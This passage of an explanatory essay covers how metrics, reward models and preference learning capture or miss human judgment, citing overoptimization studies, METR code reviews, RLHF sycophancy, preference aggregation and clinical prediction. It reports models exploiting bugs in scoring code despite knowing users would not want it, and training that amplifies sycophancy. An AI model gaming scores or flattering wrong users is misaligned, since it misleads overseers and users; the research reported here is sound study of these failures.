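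This can happen even if the machine's objective doesn't penalize the omitted attributes. The person may not end up worse off, since the gains could outweigh the losses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The objective function includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the site starts with low revenue and engagement, that no score can fall below zero, and that the machine treats the two attributes in each pair alike:

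| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, the designers have chosen the right metric. The site has plenty of diversity and little revenue, so trading some diversity for revenue improves it. After the scores reach 5, the same metric becomes harmful, although it hasn't changed and nobody has cheated. The last small gain in the machine's score, from 14 to 14.1, lowers the designers' score by nearly two points.

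The loss in this example is limited because no score can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds when each extra unit of a good is worth less or costs more than the last.

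They also prove that some remedies work. One is to forbid the machine from changing the omitted attributes, so that any improvement in its score is a real improvement. But the machine must then know which attributes were omitted, and the restriction can also prevent useful changes. In the example, the site is already using all its resources, so a machine that had to keep diversity and well-being at 7 could not improve anything.

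Another remedy is to change the objective function as circumstances change. At each review, people include the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the machine never wastes resources and doesn't change too much between reviews. The designers in the example could start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four scores reached 5. If the machine might waste resources, however, people can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately.

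To combine the two remedies, people repeatedly let the machine give up some of the attribute that matters least at the margin to gain more of the one that matters most, while it holds everything else fixed. This leads to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about how values and costs change.

These remedies help only if people know, at each review, at least roughly how much each attribute matters, and they have to work this out again whenever conditions change. The site's designers might be able to do this monthly. But the team lead, who learns about lost customers after 18 months, could approve several harmful projects before noticing that the metric needed to change.

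### Choosing the best answer too well

A reward model is a model fitted to people's choices between answers, and AI developers often train other models on its scores. Because it learns from people's overall preferences, it may capture qualities that nobody thought to list. But it can make mistakes, and a system that searches for high scores may find answers that exploit those mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, then tested how the true score changed when they used the smaller models to choose answers.

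In one method, called best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *R* is the improvement in the true score, and *d* measures how much the selected answers differ from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *a* reflects how useful the reward model is when *d* is small, and *b* reflects how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness as *d* grows.

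Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1. The true score improves by 0.9 when *d* is 1 and by 2.1 when *d* is 3. The improvement peaks at 2.5 when *d* equals *a*/(2*b*), which is 5. It falls to 2.1 when *d* is 7 and to zero when *d* is 10.

These numbers keep the arithmetic easy, but a reward model that fit them would be very reliable. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching a *d* of 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. If *b* were 0.25, the peak would come at a *d* of 2, after only about 150 answers. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers, and its results matched a formula they had chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers.

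Random error alone would not normally explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread. An answer that scores four points above average will then truly be two points better, on average. Choosing by this score yields half the apparent improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. The true score would fall only if the errors were of another kind, such as a tendency to overrate certain unusual answers.

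Those experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the approach with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable true score rises roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

That is very slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion. A talent scout gets diminishing returns from watching more players for a similar reason. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 players is better than the best of 100, but not ten times better.

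The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well, so the exact curve is uncertain. But growth was clearly much slower than in proportion to the data. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that developers should optimize harder only as the data grow, and that the safe limit on the KL divergence rises with log *M*.

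This doesn't rule out learning judgment from a few hundred cases, but it is a reason for caution. A reward model trained on little data can still improve decisions if its owners stop optimizing against it early enough. Both studies also used a reward model in place of people to supply the preferences, which were either consistent or randomly noisy. The results show what happens when a model learns such preferences imperfectly, but not how much of what people value can be learned from comparisons.

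AI systems can also exploit a score while understanding that it doesn't capture what users want. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models sometimes exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models showed that they knew users wouldn't want this. A lack of judgment therefore can't fully explain the behavior. A system may be able to recognize good work but produce something else because it scores well.

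### Writing the criteria down

Developers can make a reward easier to understand with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Another model checks each answer against the list and awards points, and the total becomes the reward. For the team lead's choice, a rubric might award points for estimating the hours of outage, identifying customers who might leave and limiting how often engineers work at night.

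A rubric makes it easier to see what the reward omits, and people can add a missing criterion without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But a rubric can still leave out something that matters, and someone has to decide how to trade off the criteria by choosing how many points each is worth. The grader can also make mistakes. It might give a plan the points for protecting engineers' sleep because the plan promises to do so, even if its schedule makes night work inevitable.

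Experts can put many of their standards into criteria, though. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a coding benchmark for which the company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. They helped write criteria for whether a change was good enough to accept, not just whether it worked. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part. Low scores on a demanding rubric give developers something to improve, but they don't show whether a model trained on the rubric would also get better at meeting standards the maintainers forgot to include.

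### Adding metrics and revising them

The obvious reply to the sceptics is to measure more things, and in the content example every added metric helps. A machine that maximizes one of the four attributes gives the designers a total value of 10. Maximizing two gives them 14.1, three gives 17.3, and only maximizing all four gives the maximum of 20.

A wrong weight can do as much harm as a missing metric. If the machine's objective function includes all four attributes but gives revenue three times the weight of each of the others, the designers again get 17.3. Campbell expected that using several imperfect indicators would reduce corruption, but acknowledged that others doubted it.

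People can also replace metrics when they find faults, as with the health-cost algorithm. Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such faults earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method on the same problem. Records from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, were enough to identify which of three measures (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) would introduce the least bias.

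AI developers also replace metrics. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether models can fix real software problems. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, notes that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured the best models' progress. One reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data may have included the problems or their solutions.

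Revising a metric requires evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the metric itself. Obermeyer and colleagues could see that cost was a poor metric because they also had records of illness. The software company can't tell from sign-ups alone that sign-ups are misleading. Someone has to talk to customers, wait for renewals or notice that the engineers look exhausted.

### Grading the whole result

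People can also judge the finished work without breaking it into metrics. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this kind of judgment with automatic scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, tried each task without seeing the tests used for scoring, and about 38% of its attempts passed them.

METR's staff then examined 15 attempts, one per task, and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time people had needed for the whole task.

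The work was therefore useful but unfinished, and the tests checked only part of what the projects required. The sample was small, the two projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers.

A larger comparison dealt with some of these problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a machine had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for inconsistency among the reviewers, METR found acceptance rates 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

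The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI can do, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

The results also don't show that models got worse at what the tests omitted. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. This is compatible with the theorem about omitted attributes because the theorem assumes fixed resources. A more capable model can write code that works better and reads better, just as a company with more engineers can build the feature and do the repairs. Acceptance rates seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weak, and the difference mostly disappeared when METR considered only models that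 were the best available when released.

Human grading is imperfect too. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement may have come from the unusual conditions, since the problems were old and the maintainers couldn't run their normal automatic checks. On average, they rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was often about finishing touches rather than overall quality.

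Reviewing everything by hand is also slow, which matters if a model needs thousands of grades to learn. METR suggests the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if language models can grade messy or subjective work well enough to replace automatic tests in training. Such a grader could read the documentation and notice confusing code, which a test can't do. But developers would need to check it against human reviewers. Even a grader that copied these maintainers perfectly would reject about a third of the human work their projects had already accepted.

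## The case that judgment can be learned from decisions and feedback

Psychologists found more than fifty years ago that a crude copy of an expert's judgment often outperforms the expert. This is evidence that a machine can learn judgment from people and do better than they do, although Agrawal and colleagues assumed in their 2025 model of automation that it can't.

### Copies that outperform the expert

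In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas made predictions from the same kind of information, such as test scores. The formulas usually did at least as well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 survey of the work that followed, Dawes reports that by 1965 Meehl could find only one study in which the clinicians predicted better, and that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed even that one. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

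Most of those formulas were fitted to outcomes. In a 1970 study, Goldberg instead fitted formulas to experts' judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores per patient to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's answers. He used no correct diagnoses to fit the formulas, but 26 of the 29 predicted the patients' later diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to.

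The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist might rate the same test results differently on Monday and Friday, but a formula gives the same answer both days. Suppose an expert's ratings consist of a steady policy plus random errors that have nothing to do with the outcome. Then

*expert's accuracy* = *policy's accuracy* × *consistency*

Accuracy is the correlation with the outcome, and consistency is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the expert's policy. If the policy's accuracy is 0.5 and the consistency is 0.8, the expert's accuracy is 0.4. A formula that captures the policy has an accuracy of 0.5. The expert would be more accurate than the formula only if their departures from the policy reflected enough real insight, such as noticing something the scores leave out.

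Dawes compared judges with several kinds of formula in five studies. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
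| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges predicted better than the judges themselves every time. But random weights did about as well, provided that each fact counted in the right direction, and equal weights did better still. So the models can't have gained much from the experts' particular weights. The experts' contribution was knowing which facts to look at and in which direction each one counted. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had noted did.

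The judges were most accurate with the ellipses, where experimenters told them the right answer after every attempt. That fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need quick, clear feedback to become good at something.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt 74% of the time and models of the officers were right 72% of the time. Goldberg rescaled the financial figures and found that most of the models then outperformed their officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time.

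### Judges and bail in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used far more data than Goldberg had, studying 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether to release each defendant before trial. The researchers trained an algorithm on records such as the current charge and past convictions to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

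The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed their court dates. The researchers estimated that using the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates.

The study describes two difficulties with these estimates. One is that a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. They may not have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because judges may also have acted on what they saw in the courtroom.

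Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers took the defendants the most lenient judges had released, whose behavior after release they knew, and had the algorithm choose which to jail, riskiest first. To reduce missed court dates as much as stricter judges did, the algorithm needed to jail only about half as many extra people.

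The other difficulty is that judges may have had goals that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. The researchers checked both and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. But they could not check for goals that the records did not reflect, such as keeping a parent at home with a young child.

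The study also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a larger scale. A model that predicted the judges' decisions chose better than the judges did, which suggests that their departures from their usual practice were mostly noise.

Algorithms don't always beat people in such comparisons. *Psychological AI* notes that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, predicts reoffending no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind that claim and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people got no feedback after each answer, and real judges rarely get such feedback.

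The New York algorithm could not determine how many people to jail. The city could use its predictions to reduce missed court dates, reduce the number of people in jail, or reduce both by smaller amounts. To choose, someone has to set a trade-off weight, which is the number of missed court dates that must be prevented to justify jailing one more person.

### When the weights matter

Dawes's results might suggest that the weight hardly matters, since equal weights did so well. But that conclusion depends on the options. Take two measurements with equal spread and a correlation of *ρ*. If one formula counts the first measurement double and another counts the second double, the correlation between the formulas' scores is

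(4 + 5*ρ*) / (5 + 4*ρ*)

When the measurements are unrelated, the correlation between the two formulas' scores is 0.8, so the formulas give similar rankings. Good students tend to do well on several measures at once, which makes the rankings even closer. But the options in a difficult trade-off tend to be good in one way and bad in another, because people quickly discard those that are bad in both. If the correlation between the measurements, *ρ*, is −0.8, the two formulas' scores are uncorrelated, and the choice of weights can completely change the ranking.

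Dawes's own example of a social decision shows how easy this is to overlook. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, while opponents said it would cause terrible injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The top-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

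The new bullet was better than the old one on both stopping power and harm, so any weights would have favored it. But there were eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both, and the choice among them depended on the weights. The researchers had split harm into two qualities, injury and risk to bystanders, whose ratings were almost identical, so weighting all three qualities equally gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. That may have been the right balance, but it resulted from how the researchers had divided up the qualities.

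### A price learned from choices

Preference learning offers another way to get the weights. It fits scores to people's choices, which produces a reward model. AI developers use preference learning in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says all the leading labs use.

First, people compare pairs of options and pick one from each pair. The developers then assume that each option *a* has a hidden score *u*(*a*), and that people usually, but not always, pick the option with the higher score. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

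*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / [exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))]

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. How often people pick each option depends only on the gap between the scores. With no gap, they pick each option half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, they pick it 95% of the time.

Next, a computer finds the scores that best explain the choices. For each choice, it calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the option the person picked. The loss is small when that probability is high and large when it is low. Suppose the team lead from the introduction picks the repairs over the new feature in 73 of 100 comparisons. The average loss is 0.69 if the gap between the two scores is 0, 0.58 if it is 1 and 0.67 if it is 2, so the best gap is about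 1. In an AI system, a neural network calculates each score from a description of the option, so it can also score options that nobody has compared.

Choices at different stakes can reveal a price. Let *R* be the yearly revenue from the feature, *h* the hours of outage that the repairs would prevent each year, and *c* what the lead thinks an hour of outage costs. If the lead's scores rise by *k* for every dollar of value, the gap in favor of the repairs is

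*gap* = *k* × (*h* × *c* − *R*)

The lead picks the repairs 73% of the time when they would prevent 40 hours of outages and the feature would bring in $400,000. That gives a gap of 1, but *k* and *c* are both still unknown. If the lead is evenly split when the feature would bring in $600,000, the gap there is zero, so preventing 40 hours of outages must be worth $600,000. That makes *c* $15,000 an hour and *k* 1/200,000. As with the bank's managers, nobody had to state the dollar value of an hour. The formula now predicts that the lead will pick the repairs only 27% of the time if the feature would bring in $800,000, which the company can check.

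Once *k* is settled, 100 choices near the break-even point would usually be enough to estimate *c* to within about $2,000. A lead who makes four real choices a year would need 25 years to provide them, but could answer 100 hypothetical questions in an afternoon, and no one would have to wait 18 months for renewals. The lead might still choose differently with real money, and the answers might depend on how the company asked the questions, as they did in the road-safety experiments.

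The learned trade-off would also reflect any mistake in the lead's forecast of how many customers an outage drives away. The company could avoid this by stating, for each plan in a pair, how many customers would leave and how many nights engineers would have to work. The lead's choices would then show how much each matters to them.

Finally, the developers use the fitted scores to train another model. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result of this training is

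*new probability* ∝ *old probability* × exp(*β* × *score*)

where *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a planning assistant recommends the repairs and the feature equally often, and the repairs score 1 point higher. Training with *β* at 1 makes it recommend the repairs 73% of the time, as the lead would. With *β* at 3, it recommends them 95% of the time. Hard training can therefore turn a mild preference into a near-certainty, even before the assistant starts to exploit errors in the scores, as Gao and colleagues found.

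### Errors that survive training

A model of an expert drops random errors but keeps consistent ones. If the lead always underestimates how much weekend outages annoy customers, the model will too.

Training can even make such an error worse. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose a manager falsely tells the assistant that customers barely notice outages, and the assistant initially agrees 20% of the time. Raters like agreement, so every answer that agrees scores half a point higher than every answer that corrects the manager. By the formula above, the assistant will agree 29% of the time after training with *β* at 1, and 65% with *β* at 4. If it had initially agreed only 1% of the time, training with *β* at 4 would raise that to 7%.

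Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed behavior in every setup they tried. They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But to apply it, developers must already know that raters have this bias and be able to recognize it in an answer.

Comparing raters with one another won't always expose a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same errors. If they are all tired and prefer short answers, for example, their ratings will pass a check for agreement.

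Raters also make mistakes because they have to judge advice before anyone knows how it turns out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes having an AI model simulate what happens after a user takes the advice, so that the evaluator can consider the simulated outcome when rating it. In the paper's tests, models trained this way served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate ratings. But the method depends on a good simulation. To help the team lead, the simulator would already have to be able to predict how outages affect renewals.

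### Values and mistakes behind the same choice

If an expert's choices reflect both values and errors, a machine should ideally learn only the values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the two can't be distinguished from behavior alone.

Suppose a team lead always picks new features over repairs. The lead might think an hour of outage costs only $6,000 and reason well from that figure. The lead might instead put the cost at $15,000 but trust a misleading dashboard. Or the lead might want to ruin the company but always pick the option that works against that goal. All three explanations fit the same choices, and more choices of the same kind won't rule any of them out.

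In the proof, a person has values *R* and a planner *p*, whatever process turns values into behavior *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Any values could produce the observed behavior if paired with the right planner. A machine could therefore predict everything a person does without having any information about what they want.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably identify their values. One of the simplest explanations is that people value doing exactly what they do, which treats every mistake as a preference. And for any sensible account of a person's values, an account with the opposite values and a planner that reverses them is about equally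 simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well. They see "no reason for despair", because a machine can assume more than simplicity without assuming that people reason well apart from random slips. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let a machine infer the rest. Because people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, they conclude that people must already share assumptions of this kind. The bail study assumed that judges wanted to release the safer defendants first, so it treated jailing low-risk defendants while releasing high-risk ones as a mistake. Without that assumption, those decisions could have been exactly what the judges wanted.

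For many purposes, it may be enough to assume that people are usually honest about their own mistakes. If a lead says, "I'd have chosen the repairs if I'd known about those outages", most people would take that as evidence of a mistake. A machine could do the same, although nothing in the lead's behavior proves that the remark is honest.

Recent work tries other assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes that a machine first learn how people behave on tasks where their goals are known, then use this to interpret their behavior on other tasks. That should work if people make similar mistakes in both settings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's way of choosing never changes. The team lead's first-year choices, for example, may reveal less about the lead's values than choices made ten years later.

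Machines could also run tests instead of just watching people choose. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. Suppose 40% of a lead's features succeed, and the lead mistakes a third of the failures for successes. The lead will think 60% succeed and choose exactly like an unbiased lead whose features actually succeed 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which lead it is watching.

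Deliberately causing a run of failures can expose confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. An unbiased person eventually gives up on the failing option, while a sufficiently confident biased person explains the failures away and sticks with it. The test would miss someone who overlooks some successes but always notices failures, because they would react to the run just as an unbiased person would. A company is also unlikely to sabotage its own projects to test a manager, though it could use a simulation. In this example, it could more easily check its own records, which would show that only 40% of the features succeeded.

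Records of people's judgments don't necessarily reveal when their values are mistaken. In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, Prewitt (2024) argues that a machine that predicts people's moral or artistic judgments hasn't shown good judgment, because the people may be wrong. Asking wiser people doesn't solve the problem, since someone has to decide who is wise. Prewitt also warns that people may start to defer to the machine. Its predictions would then become more accurate even if its judgment hadn't improved, because people's answers would have moved towards its own.

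The first objection applies to human experts too, since nobody has an independent measure of their values either. The second describes a real risk to the evidence, which developers could reduce by testing predictions against people who haven't seen the machine's answers. Such people may become hard to find, though, if everyone uses similar systems.

### Whose price the machine learns

A company that trains a model on one lead's choices at least knows whose values the model is learning, but AI developers usually combine choices from many people. If repairs win 73% of comparisons, one lead may be choosing inconsistently, or 73 of 100 leads may always pick the repairs while the other 27 never do. The formula gives a gap of 1 in both cases.

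Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10 units, mentioning the grants adds 1.2 units per student on average. But answers that mention them lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

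Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when developers collect comparisons of all pairs evenly, a model's fitted scores rank options by the Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the model ranks red first, even though three of the five prefer blue to red.

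If the developers had left green out, blue would have won by 3 to 2. The result depends on which other options are listed, even when nobody's preference between red and blue has changed. Raters can exploit this. If the three people who like blue falsely say they prefer green to red, red's total falls to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

How developers collect comparisons also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if only one person judges each comparison. But majority preferences can form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can match all three. The paper also cites a result that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows.

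In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much value can be lost when different people's choices are pooled to train one reward model. They describe such a model as fitting a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1, and that a number *β* describes how reliably people pick what they value more. When *β* is 10, someone who values one option 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. At that *β*, if each person makes only one comparison, then for some populations no method achieves more than about a fifth of the best possible average value.

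That is a worst case, and typical groups may lose much less. The loss also depends on the training method. Standard RLHF can do far worse than this once developers limit how much training may change the model, while Nash learning from human feedback still achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other allowed mix in direct comparisons, so it doesn't need to fit a single set of scores.

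In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of pooling different people's ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers on qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases, although this counts differences of a single point on a five-point scale. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

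How the researchers handled disagreement had a bigger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Some of that advantage may have come from having more ratings to learn from, about three for each answer. Even so, taking a majority vote before training discarded useful information.

Developers can record who made each choice and estimate each person's prices separately. Suppose the head of sales chooses as though an hour of outage costs $6,000, and the head of engineering as though it costs $15,000. A model fitted to both people's choices may favor whoever answered more questions. Separate models would reveal the conflict, but the company would still need a way to settle it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly notes that methods that try to represent many groups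 change who votes without necessarily fixing the voting rule.

A model can learn where people disagree even when nobody recorded who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a range of scores instead of one, using comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models weren't told which standard each comparison reflected. The researchers tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving dangerous answers. A standard model scored the dangerous answer higher than the safe one 25.1% of the time. For a model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, that fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers had chosen to give the lowest scores that much influence, which makes sense for dangerous requests, but a company that did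 the same with its managers' scores would tend to reject any project that one of them strongly disliked.

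## Can records of long-run outcomes train judgment?

Scientists rely on research taste, the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments and reading results. Like the team lead, they may wait years to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. For older ideas, those years have already passed, and archives hold millions of papers with their dates and the later papers that cited them. *PreScience* (2026), a set of seven forecasting tasks, draws on records of 502,000 papers. No company has comparable records of choices between features and repairs, so science is a good place to test whether delayed outcomes can teach a machine judgment.

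### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt so far, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv through 2024. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so the researchers paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

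The model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. During training it answers each question eight times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely, without any explanation of what makes a paper good. Citations accumulate slowly, but these already exist, so a computer can check each answer instantly.

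Language models often favor whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore asked every test question twice, swapping the order of the papers, and gave credit only if the model picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero.

These are the results for the larger of their two main models, which they built from the open model Qwen3-30B:

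| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers held back from training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, a leading general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the first test without any of this training. The trained judge led by only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be luck. It did better than GPT-5.4 on mathematics and physics but worse on computer science. Training on outcomes clearly improved the smaller model, but GPT-5.4 had already learned about as much of this skill in other ways.

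A model might also have memorized which older papers became famous. The 2025 papers are a better test, especially the 194 pairs from September to December, which appeared after the release of Qwen3-30B. The score on those pairs rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memorization can't explain the gain. However, Tong and colleagues counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old, so the test shows only that the judge can predict early popularity, which may not last.

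The judge could also take the shortcut of favoring well-known research groups, which an abstract can reveal even without authors' names. To check, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers from the same computer science professor in the same quarter, and another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved both of their main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs, so the judge had learned more than which professors and topics are popular.

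Some of what the model learned also carried over to new fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, compared with 81.2% for the version also trained on physics. The biology result is weaker than it looks in the table because the improvement is only nine pairs.

### Judging an idea before the results are in

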